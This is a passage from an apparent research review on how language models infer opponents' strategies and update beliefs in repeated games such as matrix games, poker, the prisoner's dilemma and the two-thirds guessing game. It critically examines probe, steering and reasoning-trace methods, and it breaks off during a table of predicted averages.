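The control described earlier, a linear predictor trained on the raw game information, did about as well as the probe on the opponent's mix of moves but stayed at chance on its type. The correct log odds from the earlier example, written for any two types that start out equally likely, show why:

$$\log\frac{P(1\mid h)}{P(2\mid h)} = n_A \log\frac{\pi_1(A)}{\pi_2(A)} + n_B \log\frac{\pi_1(B)}{\pi_2(B)}$$

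where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two types' strategies. The counts come from the log and the ratios from the description of the types, and the formula multiplies them. A linear predictor can add its inputs but can't multiply them. A linear probe has the same limitation, so when it succeeds, the model must already have combined the two sources.

But the model may not have combined them as Bayes' rule requires. It could have compared the share of As in the log with each type's stated probability and favoured the closer type. With strategies of 0.28 and 0.63, that rule switches types when the share of As passes 0.455, while Bayes' rule switches at 0.451. The two rules therefore nearly always pick the same type, but they differ in the confidence they assign to it. Under Bayes' rule, six As in ten moves make the second type about nine times as likely as the first, while sixty in a hundred make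 it more than three billion times as likely, although the share of As is the same. A tougher control would give the simple predictor this comparison of shares as an input.

Sobotka and colleagues also measured how much the probe has to learn. They calculated how many bits it takes to send the opponents' types to someone who already has the activations and trains a probe on the types as they arrive. A probe that had to learn the inference itself would predict badly for a long time, and the message would be long. Activations from early layers did not shorten the message. Those from the best layers cut it to a little over half its length for Llama and Qwen, and to about five-sixths for gpt-oss. This is good evidence that the models do much of the inference themselves, at least the two larger ones. Nonlinear probes leave more doubt about whether the model or the probe does the inference. *Emergent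 World Beliefs* (2025), which relies mainly on nonlinear probes, reports that a transformer's activations in Texas Hold'em poker correlate with theoretically correct beliefs.

### First and latest moves

To see how the activations represent the log, the researchers trained a separate probe on Llama's round 15 activations to recover each of the opponent's earlier moves. The probes for the first and latest moves became nearly perfect after about 20 passes through the training data, while those for moves in the middle needed more. Psychologists find similar primacy and recency effects in people's memory for lists. Even in round 15, the opponent's first move accounted for more of the variation in Llama's activations than the opponent's type did.

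Sobotka and colleagues infer that an opponent could exploit the pattern by cooperating at the start, defecting in the middle and cooperating again near the end, but the decoding results alone do not establish this. How quickly a probe learns to recover a move measures how prominently the activations encode it, and a prominent move may still have little influence on the model's belief. The first move is also at the same position in every log, and the latest comes just before the question, which could make both easy to decode for reasons unrelated to the game.

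Reordering the log would directly test whether the primacy effect extends to what the model infers. When each type draws its moves independently, their order carries no information, so two logs with the same counts should produce the same belief. The effect would appear as a change in belief when a single B is moved from round 7 to round 1.

### Updates that shrink

Early in the matrix games, Llama's decoded belief about the opponent's type changed by about the right amount after each move. As the log grew, the changes became too small, and by round 10 their correlation with the correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value. Changes in stated beliefs had a lower correlation from the start, and it also declined.

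Smaller updates are enough to produce a fall in correlation of the size that Sobotka and colleagues observed, so the fall is not independent evidence of a second problem. Suppose early updates have a slope of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the correct ones. If the slope drops to 0.3 and the noise in the read-out stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.37.

In poker and The Chameleon, coherence halved by the third turn, but the standard of correctness is less reliable in these games. In the matrix games, the prompt gives each type's strategy, so everyone agrees on how strong the evidence is. For poker, the researchers got the likelihoods by asking the opponent model how it would bet with each possible card. The player can't see those probabilities, so if it expects different betting habits, it can update sensibly and still have low coherence.

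Sobotka and colleagues describe the shrinking as a drift away from Bayesian updating. At least three mechanisms could cause it, and they make different predictions for late rounds:

| Mechanism | If the belief is near even | If the belief is already strong |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting: old moves lose their influence | a new move has its full effect | confirming moves add little, contrary moves cut too deep |
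| Ceiling: the read-out can't express a stronger belief | a new move has its full effect | little change in either direction |
| Averaging: the belief follows the share of As, whatever the number of rounds | a new move has a small effect | a new move has a small effect |

The first move is among the easiest to recover by decoding. It should be the hardest if the model forgot moves as they aged, so forgetting explains these results poorly. The whole log also stays in the prompt, so the model can look up any move again.

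The beliefs a probe reads could plausibly reach a ceiling. With strategies of 0.28 and 0.63, correct beliefs reach about 98 per cent after 15 typical rounds, or sooner if the types are more distinct. The correct log odds keep growing after that, but the model's activations limit how far the probe's reading can rise. Stated beliefs can also have a ceiling, because a model that writes probabilities to two decimals can't go above 0.99 without claiming certainty.

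A model would be averaging if it used the cruder rule and told the types apart by the share of As. After ten rounds, one more move changes that share by less than a tenth, and after thirty by about a thirtieth at most. Such a model would usually identify the right type, but its response to each new move would shrink even though it was still using all the earlier moves. An average over all games mixes the three mechanisms together, and splitting the late rounds by how strong the belief already is would help to separate them.

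Shrinking updates also appear in work that does without probes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers from a consistent persona and measured how likely the model was to answer in the same way. The log odds grew roughly as

$$\log o_N = b + cN^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ the starting log odds, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the tenth example adds only about a sixth as much as the first. Their model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the language model's probabilities on data they had held back. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) builds the same slowdown into its account of how language models learn the structure behind a sequence. Bigelow and colleagues' examples all pointed towards one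 persona, though, so their curve can't reveal how strongly a contrary example would count, which is where a ceiling and forgetting come apart.

### When updates look too large

Other experiments appear to find the opposite fault. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, up to 100 flips of a biased coin. The smaller models' probabilities for heads stayed too close to one half, while the larger models' often moved towards 0 or 1 even though the correct estimate stayed moderate.

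The over-reaction may come from how the researchers measured it. The prompt asked the model to predict the next flip, and the researchers used the probability that it would answer "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. That probability is not the model's forecast of how likely the coin is to land heads, so a value near 1 need not mean the model is overconfident.

A second task in BayesBench avoids the difficulty because the answers are fixed types. The models saw 50 film ratings from one of four types of viewer and had to infer the type. Larger models were better at this. But knowing a type helps only if the model can also predict what that type will do next, and larger models did not reliably get better at predicting how the same viewer would rate another film.

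Poker is a harder test because the strength of the evidence depends on how the opponent plays. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (2026), Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 stated beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B in two-player poker. They compared each belief with two calculated distributions over the opponent's hand, one based only on the cards and the other based on both the cards and the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the cards-only distribution, as if it had made little use of the opponent's actions.

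But they were closer by only 0.014 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.011 to 0.017), on a distance measure with a maximum of about 1. The difference is statistically clear but tiny in practice, and the model's other errors are much larger. It gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17 per cent when the correct figure was 66. Its beliefs misplace about half the probability and are far from both distributions, so the result is poor evidence that Llama works out the card odds and then ignores the betting.

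In Ilanyan and Jain's study, Llama's updates were three to six times too large and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct ones. Sobotka and colleagues found that the same model's updates became too small, but the two studies measure size differently. A regression slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the model's updates to the spread of the correct ones, so Ilanyan and Jain's figures imply a slope of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, also well below 1. Llama's stated beliefs changed a lot, but hardly any of the change followed the evidence. The correlation could be low partly because the correct updates depend on how the researchers expected the opponent to bet, and Llama may have expected something different.

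### Do the beliefs guide the moves?

To test whether models use the decoded beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's direction for a chosen belief, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 20, to the activations during play. They checked whether the model's move probabilities moved closer to those it produces when the belief is true. In the matrix games, this happened in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, steering did no better than chance.

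A weak effect can mean that the model makes little use of the belief, or that the probe's direction captures only a small part of what the model uses. Sobotka and colleagues reply that the distinction matters little, because later layers can read the accurate information directly, and a model that doesn't act on it fails to use it in either case. That is a fair point about how well the model could play, but the distinction matters more for explaining what guides the model's choices, since the model could act on a richer representation that steering hardly changes. There is some sign of a connection between belief and choice in Llama, where the opponent's type becomes much easier to decode around layer 30 and the model's next move becomes easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. This order is consistent with the model inferring the type before choosing a move, although it is only a correlation.

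Their second test, which needs no steering, found that best-responding to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of matrix games. This figure counts any gain, however small, so it can overstate how much information the model wastes. The test compares a definite move with the model's probabilities for both moves. If A has an average payoff of 6 and B has one of 4, a model that gives A a probability of 0.98 has an expected payoff of 5.96. Choosing A outright yields 6, which counts as an improvement.

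With two options, the best response scores more than the model's own play whenever it picks the better move and the model gave the other move any probability. The 95 per cent is therefore essentially the rate at which the decoded belief points to the better move, and a player can come fairly close to that rate without reading the log. In half of all games with random payoffs, one option scores more whatever the opponent does, and a player who always assumed an even split between A and B would pick the better move in about 86 per cent of games. The average gain in points is a better measure of how much the models waste.

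A bias towards one label is stronger evidence that something goes wrong between belief and move. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to its decoded belief, but when B was the best response, the probability of B was much lower and varied widely. The extra probability stayed with the letter A when Sobotka and colleagues reversed the order of the options, which they had done because they first took the bias for a preference for whichever option came first.

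They also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' move probabilities considerably and weakened the preference for A, but it did not consistently raise payoffs. Stating an accurate belief in plain words is evidently not enough to ensure better play, as Cosentino and colleagues also find when models bargain with information about the other side's preferences.

Models can choose good moves without an accurate belief about the opponent's type. Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama chose the best response 94 per cent of the time, and Qwen 86 per cent, in the version of the type game with payoffs alone, even though their beliefs about the type were less accurate there than in the other two versions. The researchers suggest that the models may choose a move directly from the log and the payoffs. The game may also make good moves easier to find. If the opponent mixes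 moves in equilibrium, both options have the same expected payoff, so either is a best response. When the equilibrium has the opponent always choosing one option, that choice is easy to predict from the log.

### Models that reason before they answer

The three main models named their moves without writing reasoning first. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests of stated beliefs with three more models. GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026) also answered directly, while GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) reasoned in writing first. The researchers could not probe these additional models because they are closed.

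Reasoning greatly improved stated beliefs on almost every task. It also reversed the result for coloured rounds. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more accurate when they had to take the colours into account, as a perfect reasoner should, while GPT-5.4 mini became less accurate, like the open-weight models. The weakness in combining inferences thus seems specific to models that must do all the combining before the first word of the answer. Reasoning also removed most of the preference for one label, though GPT-5.4 mini still had a preference, this time for B.

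Coherence declined over the rounds in all three models, though more slowly in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results come from stated beliefs alone, so a faulty probe can't explain the decline, but a ceiling on the probabilities the models write down could.

GPT-5.4 mini's moves mostly matched its beliefs in the smallest games. Best-responding to its own stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 per cent of games with two options, and in 28.1 per cent of games with three. A model that spread its probability over several moves would score far worse on this measure, so GPT-5.4 mini must usually have chosen a single move, and usually the best one given its belief. The low figure for two options is less impressive because so many of those games have an option that is better whatever the opponent does.

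More recent work suggests that calculating updated beliefs is no longer the main obstacle. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify an invented class of protein from a series of simulated experiments and compared the models' beliefs with the exact answer after each result. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the exact probabilities when a formula existed and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When no formula existed, they came close by writing and running code. The task is not a game, and the prompt tells the model how likely each result is for each class. Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games provide the same kind of information for each opponent type, but poker and haggling do not.

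## How a belief forms within one turn of written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing may revise its belief about its opponent many times before it makes a move. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed those revisions sentence by sentence. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (January 2025), an open-weight reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 50 against each of the five fixed strategies described earlier: ALLC, ALLD, RANDOM, tit-for-tat (TFT) and GRIM.

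Each game lasted 30 rounds. The prompt gave the payoffs, a 70 per cent chance that the game would continue after each round, and the moves from the ten most recent rounds. It did not name the game or the opponent's strategy. It also left out what the model had written in earlier rounds, so the model had to infer the opponent's strategy again each round.

To follow the belief, the researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence, as described earlier, and read the model's answer probabilities for two multiple-choice questions: which of the five types is the opponent, and will you cooperate or defect? To find out which sentences mattered, they deleted one sentence at a time, ran the rest of the text through the model again and compared its predictions for every later word:

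$$D_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(i \to j)}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(j-i)}$$

$\mathrm{KL}(i \to j)$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's predictions in sentence $j$ with and without sentence $i$. Deleting a sentence affects nearby sentences most, so the denominator is the average divergence for all pairs of sentences the same distance apart in that trace. The researchers treated $j$ as dependent on $i$ when the ratio was at least 8.

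### Round 14 against an unconditional cooperator

In round 14 of one game against ALLC, the model's first ten sentences restate the prompt. At that point it leans towards cooperating and has no clear belief about its opponent. Around the eleventh sentence, it writes that the opponent has cooperated in "almost all rounds", and the probability of ALLC starts to rise. Deleting that sentence changes the model's predictions in the later sentences where the belief settles.

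The "almost" is a mistake, and the model goes back over the log several times ("Wait, ...") before correcting it. The probability of ALLC swings widely until the thirty-fourth sentence, about halfway through, where the model writes, "So regardless of my choice, the opponent has always Cooperated." Within about five more sentences, the probability of defecting, which is the best reply to ALLC, jumps and stays high to the end.

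The inference depends on the words "regardless of my choice", because only continued cooperation after the model defects distinguishes ALLC from TFT and GRIM.

### When beliefs settle, and on what

Tirapongprasert and colleagues count a belief as settled once it no longer departs from its final value. They also compared the model's answers before any reasoning with its answers after the full trace:

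| Opponent | Belief settles (median, per cent of trace) | Correct type, before → after (per cent) | Probability of best action, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 29 | 91 → 96 | 0.34 → 0.94 |
| ALLC | 40 | 2 → 88 | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| RANDOM | 67 | 0 → 26 | 0.32 → 0.87 |
| GRIM | 82 | 10 → 21 | 0.41 → 0.88 |
| TFT | 88 | 49 → 51 | 0.71 → 0.35 |

The choice of action settles much later, at a median of 98 per cent of the way through the trace. Against ALLC and ALLD, about 31 per cent of the reasoning goes into identifying the opponent. Against the harder opponents, that share halves, and by the late rounds about half of the text is backtracking and reciting the log.

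The last two columns don't rise and fall together. Reasoning hardly changes how often the model recognises TFT, but it halves the probability that the model plays the right move against it. Against RANDOM, the model usually names the wrong type and still plays well. The simplest explanation is that reasoning makes this model more likely to defect against any opponent. Before reasoning, its probability of defecting is about 0.3 against each of ALLC, ALLD, RANDOM and TFT. Afterwards, it is 0.65 against TFT and between 0.83 and 0.94 against the other three. A general preference for defecting would score well against every opponent in the table except TFT.

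Even the GRIM score overstates how well the model plays. Once the model defects against GRIM, defecting is correct in every remaining round, so a score that judges rounds separately counts those later defections as correct even though the model's first defection made them necessary. A player who first defects in round 8 earns 48 points over 30 rounds, compared with 90 for a player who never defects.

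Beliefs make some difference to the model's moves. In the tit-for-tat (TFT) rounds, it tends to cooperate when it ends with the right identification and defect when it ends with the wrong one.

### Talked out of the right answer

In 94.6 per cent of the TFT rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the trace. In round 10 of one game, the probability of TFT rises to nearly 1 and falls sharply, twice. It rises again around sentence 50 and stays high until sentence 67, when the model mentions one of its own earlier defections ("But in Round 3, I Defected again, and..."). By sentence 75, the probability of TFT has fallen to about zero and the probability of defecting has begun to rise.

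The 94.6 per cent figure is less bad than it seems. The model picks TFT in about half of these rounds before it writes anything, and its belief then shifts repeatedly over dozens of sentences, so TFT will often have been the favourite at some point. Accuracy also rose slightly between the start and the end of the traces, so reasoning corrected at least as many wrong first answers as it spoiled right ones. The shifts may be smaller than they appear, because answer probabilities can overstate a slight preference.

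*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which studies arithmetic, uses a stricter test that would help here. The test counts an answer as a commitment only if every later reading is also correct. By that standard, none of these traces shows a commitment to TFT, since all of them ended on another type.

### How defection hides the evidence

Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the failure as premature commitment to a wrong belief. That description fits the game as a whole better than it fits single traces, because within a trace the belief settles later in the TFT rounds than against any other opponent. Over the game, the average probability of TFT falls from 0.56 in rounds 1–10 to 0.48 and then 0.43 in the next two blocks of ten, while the probability of defecting rises from 0.55 to 0.73. Sentences that express confusion also become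 rarer, whether or not the belief is right.

Since no reasoning carries over between rounds, a wrong belief can persist only if the model misreads similar logs in the same way or if its own moves shape the next log. In the second case, the model defects, TFT copies the defection, the copy looks like the behaviour of ALLD, and the model defects again. After ten rounds of mutual defection, TFT, ALLD and a provoked GRIM all fit the visible log perfectly. The model could identify TFT only by cooperating, which it has no reason to do if it is convinced that it faces ALLD.

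The same habit is harmless against ALLC, because defecting is tempting and also helps identify the opponent's type. Each time the opponent cooperates despite a defection, the evidence for ALLC grows. The average probability assigned to the correct type rises from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 0.98 in the next ten.

Game theorists call a stable pattern of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player's belief has to agree with the feedback that player receives, but it needn't be correct (*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, 2026). As long as the model keeps defecting, the belief that its opponent is ALLD correctly predicts every move TFT makes. Denrell (2024) analyses the corresponding bias in learning in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. People who avoid an option that looks bad never find out that they have underrated it, and he proves that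 most Bayesian learners are affected too. Getting stuck therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is updating its beliefs incorrectly.

Whether a player should test its belief depends on what the test costs. Suppose that, after ten rounds of mutual defection, a player thinks the opponent is TFT with probability $p$ and otherwise expects it to defect forever. With a 70 per cent chance of continuing, permanent defection is worth $1/(1-0.7) \approx 3.3$ points. The player could instead cooperate once, defect in the following round while watching what the opponent does, and return to cooperation if the opponent turns out to be TFT. Against TFT that plan is worth

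$$0 + 0.7\,(5 + 0.7 \times 7) \approx 6.9$$

where 7 is the value of re-establishing cooperation after a defection. The test gains about 3.6 points against TFT and loses 1 against an opponent that always defects, so it pays whenever $p$ is above about 0.22. A player who started with equal probabilities and saw only those ten rounds would put about a third on TFT, and should try cooperating.

In older work on programmed agents, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) found in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* that this sort of exploration significantly improved a player that builds a model of its rival in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

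A companion study by the same team, *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), suggests that missing evidence is part of the problem. Copies of Gemma-3-12B (2025) played each other, and each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping by accident. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to probe its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, and by round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again. Across games, agents with no special instructions returned to cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14). When they could exchange messages, that rose to 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27). Messages can reveal an intention that a run of defections hides, though talking may also make the agents more cooperative for other reasons.

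### Ambiguity or error?

In the games against fixed strategies, the model sees a window of only ten rounds, so a low probability on the true type is sometimes the right answer, as Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge. GRIM is the clearest case, because it looks like ALLC and TFT until the model first defects. Afterwards it looks like TFT until the model cooperates again, and once GRIM's last cooperation has dropped out of the window, it looks like ALLD as well. Accuracy against GRIM was 21 per cent, probably largely because the visible rounds often didn't distinguish it from other strategies.

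Ambiguous evidence doesn't explain the model's errors on RANDOM. The chance that ten coin-flips match what any of the other four strategies would have done is under 1 per cent, and a single mismatch rules out a deterministic strategy. A perfect reasoner would be almost certain of RANDOM from a full window, but the model gives it an average probability of only 0.39 in rounds 21–30. Some errors on TFT also contradict the log. TFT always cooperates in round 1, which stays visible until round 11, so the model should be able to rule out ALLD before round 12.

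After that, the same wrong answer can be a reasonable guess or a mistake, depending on which ten rounds are visible. Scoring the model against the exact probability of each type given those rounds, instead of against the true type, would distinguish reasonable guesses from mistakes.

### Does the belief cause the move?

Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested whether changes in belief come before changes in the intended action. If $b_k$ is the belief after sentence $k$ and $d_k$ the probability of defecting, their model has roughly the form

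$$\Delta d_k = \sum_l \beta_{dd,l}\,\Delta d_{k-l} + \sum_l \beta_{bd,l}\,\Delta b_{k-l} + \varepsilon_k$$

with a matching equation for belief. Past changes in belief predicted changes in action better than the reverse, at every lag and for every opponent. The gap between the standardised coefficients was largest for ALLC (0.168) and smallest for GRIM (0.032).

This is Granger causality, which *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) describes as a predictive notion that supports causal claims only if nothing hidden drives both series. The order in which the model writes is an obvious candidate for a hidden driver here. It usually reviews the log, then names the opponent, then works out payoffs. The belief would therefore come first even if the model would defect whichever opponent it named, and the results against RANDOM suggest that it often would.

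Deleting sentences is an intervention, but it measures changes in the model's predicted words, not in its final move. The later text also stays fixed, including any sentence that already states the deleted one's conclusion. If the model has read the log correctly three times, deleting one reading may have little effect even though the inference depends on having at least one. A large effect therefore shows that later text depends on the deleted sentence, but the sentence may have mattered even if the effect is small.

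Letting the model continue from the edited text is a better test. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, generating 100 continuations from each sentence. They also blocked the model's attention to single sentences, which is similar to deleting them, and the results agreed only weakly with those from the continuations (average rank correlation 0.20). In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that models often write a removed idea back in later. Sentences the model might have written itself affected its decisions more than sentences inserted from outside, whose effects were small and unstable. For the prisoner's dilemma, the equivalent test would be to replace "this looks like ALLD" with a natural sentence favouring TFT, let the model finish, and count how often it cooperates.

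The researchers also looked for ideas missing from the text, using a method that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce later. In round 17 of a TFT game, the method detected "exploit" 605 tokens before the model wrote it. It detected words about punishment more often against TFT, GRIM and RANDOM than against ALLC and ALLD. The activations carry some information about the opponent that is missing from the text, but the researchers didn't alter them to test whether the model's moves would change.

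### How far one small model generalises

Any player that keeps defecting against tit-for-tat (TFT) will produce the same uninformative log. Researchers have to test each model separately to learn how readily it falls into repeated defection and whether it then tries cooperating to see how the opponent responds.

Larger models can also stop testing too soon. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 (2025) to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, one correct 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. All three models tended to settle on one helper within a few rounds and keep it for the rest of the 50 rounds. In many runs, they chose the less accurate helper. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that in the prisoner's dilemma,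 Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in only 4.5 per cent of rounds after an opponent's defection, and Gemini 3 Flash in 0.3 per cent. Such models would rarely gather the evidence that distinguishes tit-for-tat (TFT) from always defecting (ALLD). However, their low cooperation rates could come from a policy of retaliation rather than a mistaken belief.

Beliefs also settle at different points in different models. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that on mathematics, logic and science questions gemma-4-26B often reached its final answer after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that models reached their answers earlier on easier questions, and that larger models reached theirs earlier than smaller ones. The ordering from ALLD to TFT is therefore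 likely to hold more widely than the exact figures of 29 and 88 per cent.

The 14-billion-parameter model's trouble with identifying opponents may not carry over to newer models. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 picked up opponents' patterns much earlier than people did in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used only one wording of the game, and rewording a prompt can change how models play. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues had two copies of GPT-5.2 play each other. When they reworded the description of the copies' shared persona without changing its strategy, cooperation fell from 98 to 23 per cent.

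## Repeated number-guessing games, and what falling guesses show

A guess in the two-thirds game implies a particular expected average, unlike a defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which is compatible with many beliefs about the opponent. A player who guesses $g$ and is trying to hit two-thirds of the average must expect an average of about $1.5g$. A guess of 33.3 implies an expected average of 50, 22.2 implies 33.3, and 14.8 implies 22.2. The average includes the player's own guess, but this hardly matters in a large group.

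Level-k analysis converts guesses into depths of reasoning, usually by assuming that level-0 players average 50, but people don't all start there. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), only 13 of 35 recorded beliefs about the average guess of non-strategic players were exactly 50. Someone who expects those players to average 33 and guesses 22 has taken one step of reasoning, but an analysis that starts at 50 would count two. Other people work down from the top of the range. Two-thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so no higher guess makes sense, and if everyone sees that, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either. A guess of 44.4 takes two steps of this reasoning, but an analysis that starts at 50 would place it below level 1.

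With only two players, a guess may not reveal any belief about the opponent, because the lower number always wins and zero is at least as good as any other choice whatever the opponent does. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier experiment in which only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of conference audiences chose zero. They had five language models play the two-player game and used GPT-4o to sort the 500 explanations. None contained the argument that zero is best regardless of the opponent.

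### Three ways to produce the same fall

When people or models play several rounds, their guesses usually fall towards zero. Suppose everyone in a group guesses 33.3, then 22.2, 14.8 and 9.9. They may be revising their beliefs about one another, assuming after each round that the others will reason one step further. They may be multiplying the last average by two-thirds each time, starting from 50, without considering how anyone else thinks. Or they may remember that zero is the equilibrium and that groups approach it gradually, and lower their guesses to match without using the results.

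The first two possibilities fit one formula:

$$g_t = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{k_t} A_{t-1}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the last average and $k_t$ the number of steps the player takes from it. If $k_t$ is always 1, guesses in a group of identical players fall by a third each round, although nobody's depth of reasoning ever changes. Only a change in $k_t$ in response to the results would show that a player has revised its view of the others' depth.

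To tell the explanations apart, a researcher can keep the last average the same and change the history before it:

| Last three averages | Fixed multiplier | Revised belief | Recalled equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.5, 27, 18 | 12 | 8 (expects 12) | near 0 |
| 18, 18, 18 | 12 | 12 (expects 18) | near 0 |
| 8, 12, 18 | 12 | 18 (expects 27) | near 0 |

A player could also produce the guesses under "revised belief" by extending a trend in the numbers, without thinking about the other players. Replacing the opponents with newcomers who haven't seen the log would distinguish the two. Newcomers should average near 37, as people do in a first round, so a player who reasons about them would raise its guess to about 25, while one who only extends the trend in the first log would still guess 8.

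Withholding the results is another useful control. Alekseenko and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Roberto Weber in which people's guesses fell even when they weren't told the results, though more slowly. Part of the fall in people's guesses therefore does not come from evidence about the other players. Changing the multiplier from 2/3 to 4/3 makes recall easier to detect. The equilibrium is then 100, so a model that has only memorized zero as the answer will move its guesses in the wrong direction.

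### Models over several rounds

The earliest results, on models released in 2023 or before, appear in *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests* (Lu, 2024) and its journal version, *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (Lu, 2025). The data came from *Economics Arena for Large Language Models* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, played six rounds and saw up to three past rounds of everyone's choices. Their first guesses put them between level 0 and level 1, below typical human players, and most models' guesses then converged towards zero. Guo, Wang and colleagues also found that some models won more often when they could see the game's history.

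Lu also mixed models with higher and lower starting levels, and both kinds converged faster than they did among their own kind. A fixed multiplier would explain this only for the less strategic models. Suppose half the group starts at 50 and half at 33.3, and everyone then guesses two-thirds of the last average. The average is 41.7, so everyone's next guess is 27.8. That is a 44 per cent fall for the players who began at 50 but only a 17 per cent fall for the others, and either kind would have fallen 33 per cent in a group of its own. If both kinds really did speed up, the more strategic models were doing something beyond multiplying the last average, though their guesses alone don't show what.

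Kader and Lee (2024) ran a longer game in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. The October 2025 version of the paper includes three reasoning models: o1-preview (2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking (2025). Each model played ten rounds in a group of 11 copies of itself and saw the average and the target after every round. All the models except Gemini 1.5 Flash ended close to zero, and the reasoning models got there sooner. But a group that starts at 33.3 and multiplies its guess by two-thirds each round reaches 0.9 by round 10, so a model can get close to zero without revising a belief. Getting there sooner requires either more steps of reasoning per round or recall of the game's solution.

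The results with a multiplier of 4/3 do count against pure recall. The models' first guesses were mostly near 50, as if they had no strategy. Their guesses then rose, and all but Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 100. A model that had known or worked out the equilibrium should have guessed high from the start, so the results of earlier rounds must have moved the guesses. But simply multiplying by 4/3 each round would also raise them, from 50 to 66.7 to 88.9 and then to the ceiling of 100.

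In single rounds, Kader and Lee estimated depth with a cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. The mixture depends only on $\tau$, the average number of reasoning steps. At $\tau = 1.5$, a player who takes two steps expects 40 per cent of the others to guess at random and 60 per cent to take one step. This player expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7, rather than the 22.2 of a level-2 player.

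For o1-preview, the estimate was 4.42 in the standard game and 0.95 with a multiplier of 4/3, where the estimate for every other model was zero. Kader and Lee suspect that training data mostly cover versions in which the guesses go down. The estimate for o1-preview was also lower in less famous games, at 2.84 in a two-player guessing game where each side has its own multiplier and 1.21 in the 11–20 game. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it, with a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other. The estimates for people rose instead, from 0.00 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 1.09) in the standard game to 1.78 and 3.14 in these two games. Familiarity would explain the pattern for o1-preview, but the games differ in other ways, and a human estimate of zero in the standard game suggests that the measure is fragile.

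### Asking for the expected average

None of these experiments asked the models what average they expected. Vignesh Natarajkumar, Takayuki Ito and Rafik Hadfi did, in a paper collected by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*. Four Qwen 2.5 models (2024) of different sizes played one another for five rounds. They chose numbers from 0 to 200, the target was half the average, and each model predicted the average before it chose:

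| Round | Actual average | 1.5B predicts | 3B predicts | 7B predicts | 14B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 38.75 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 38.75 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 19.25 | 26.5 | 35 | 40 | 25 |

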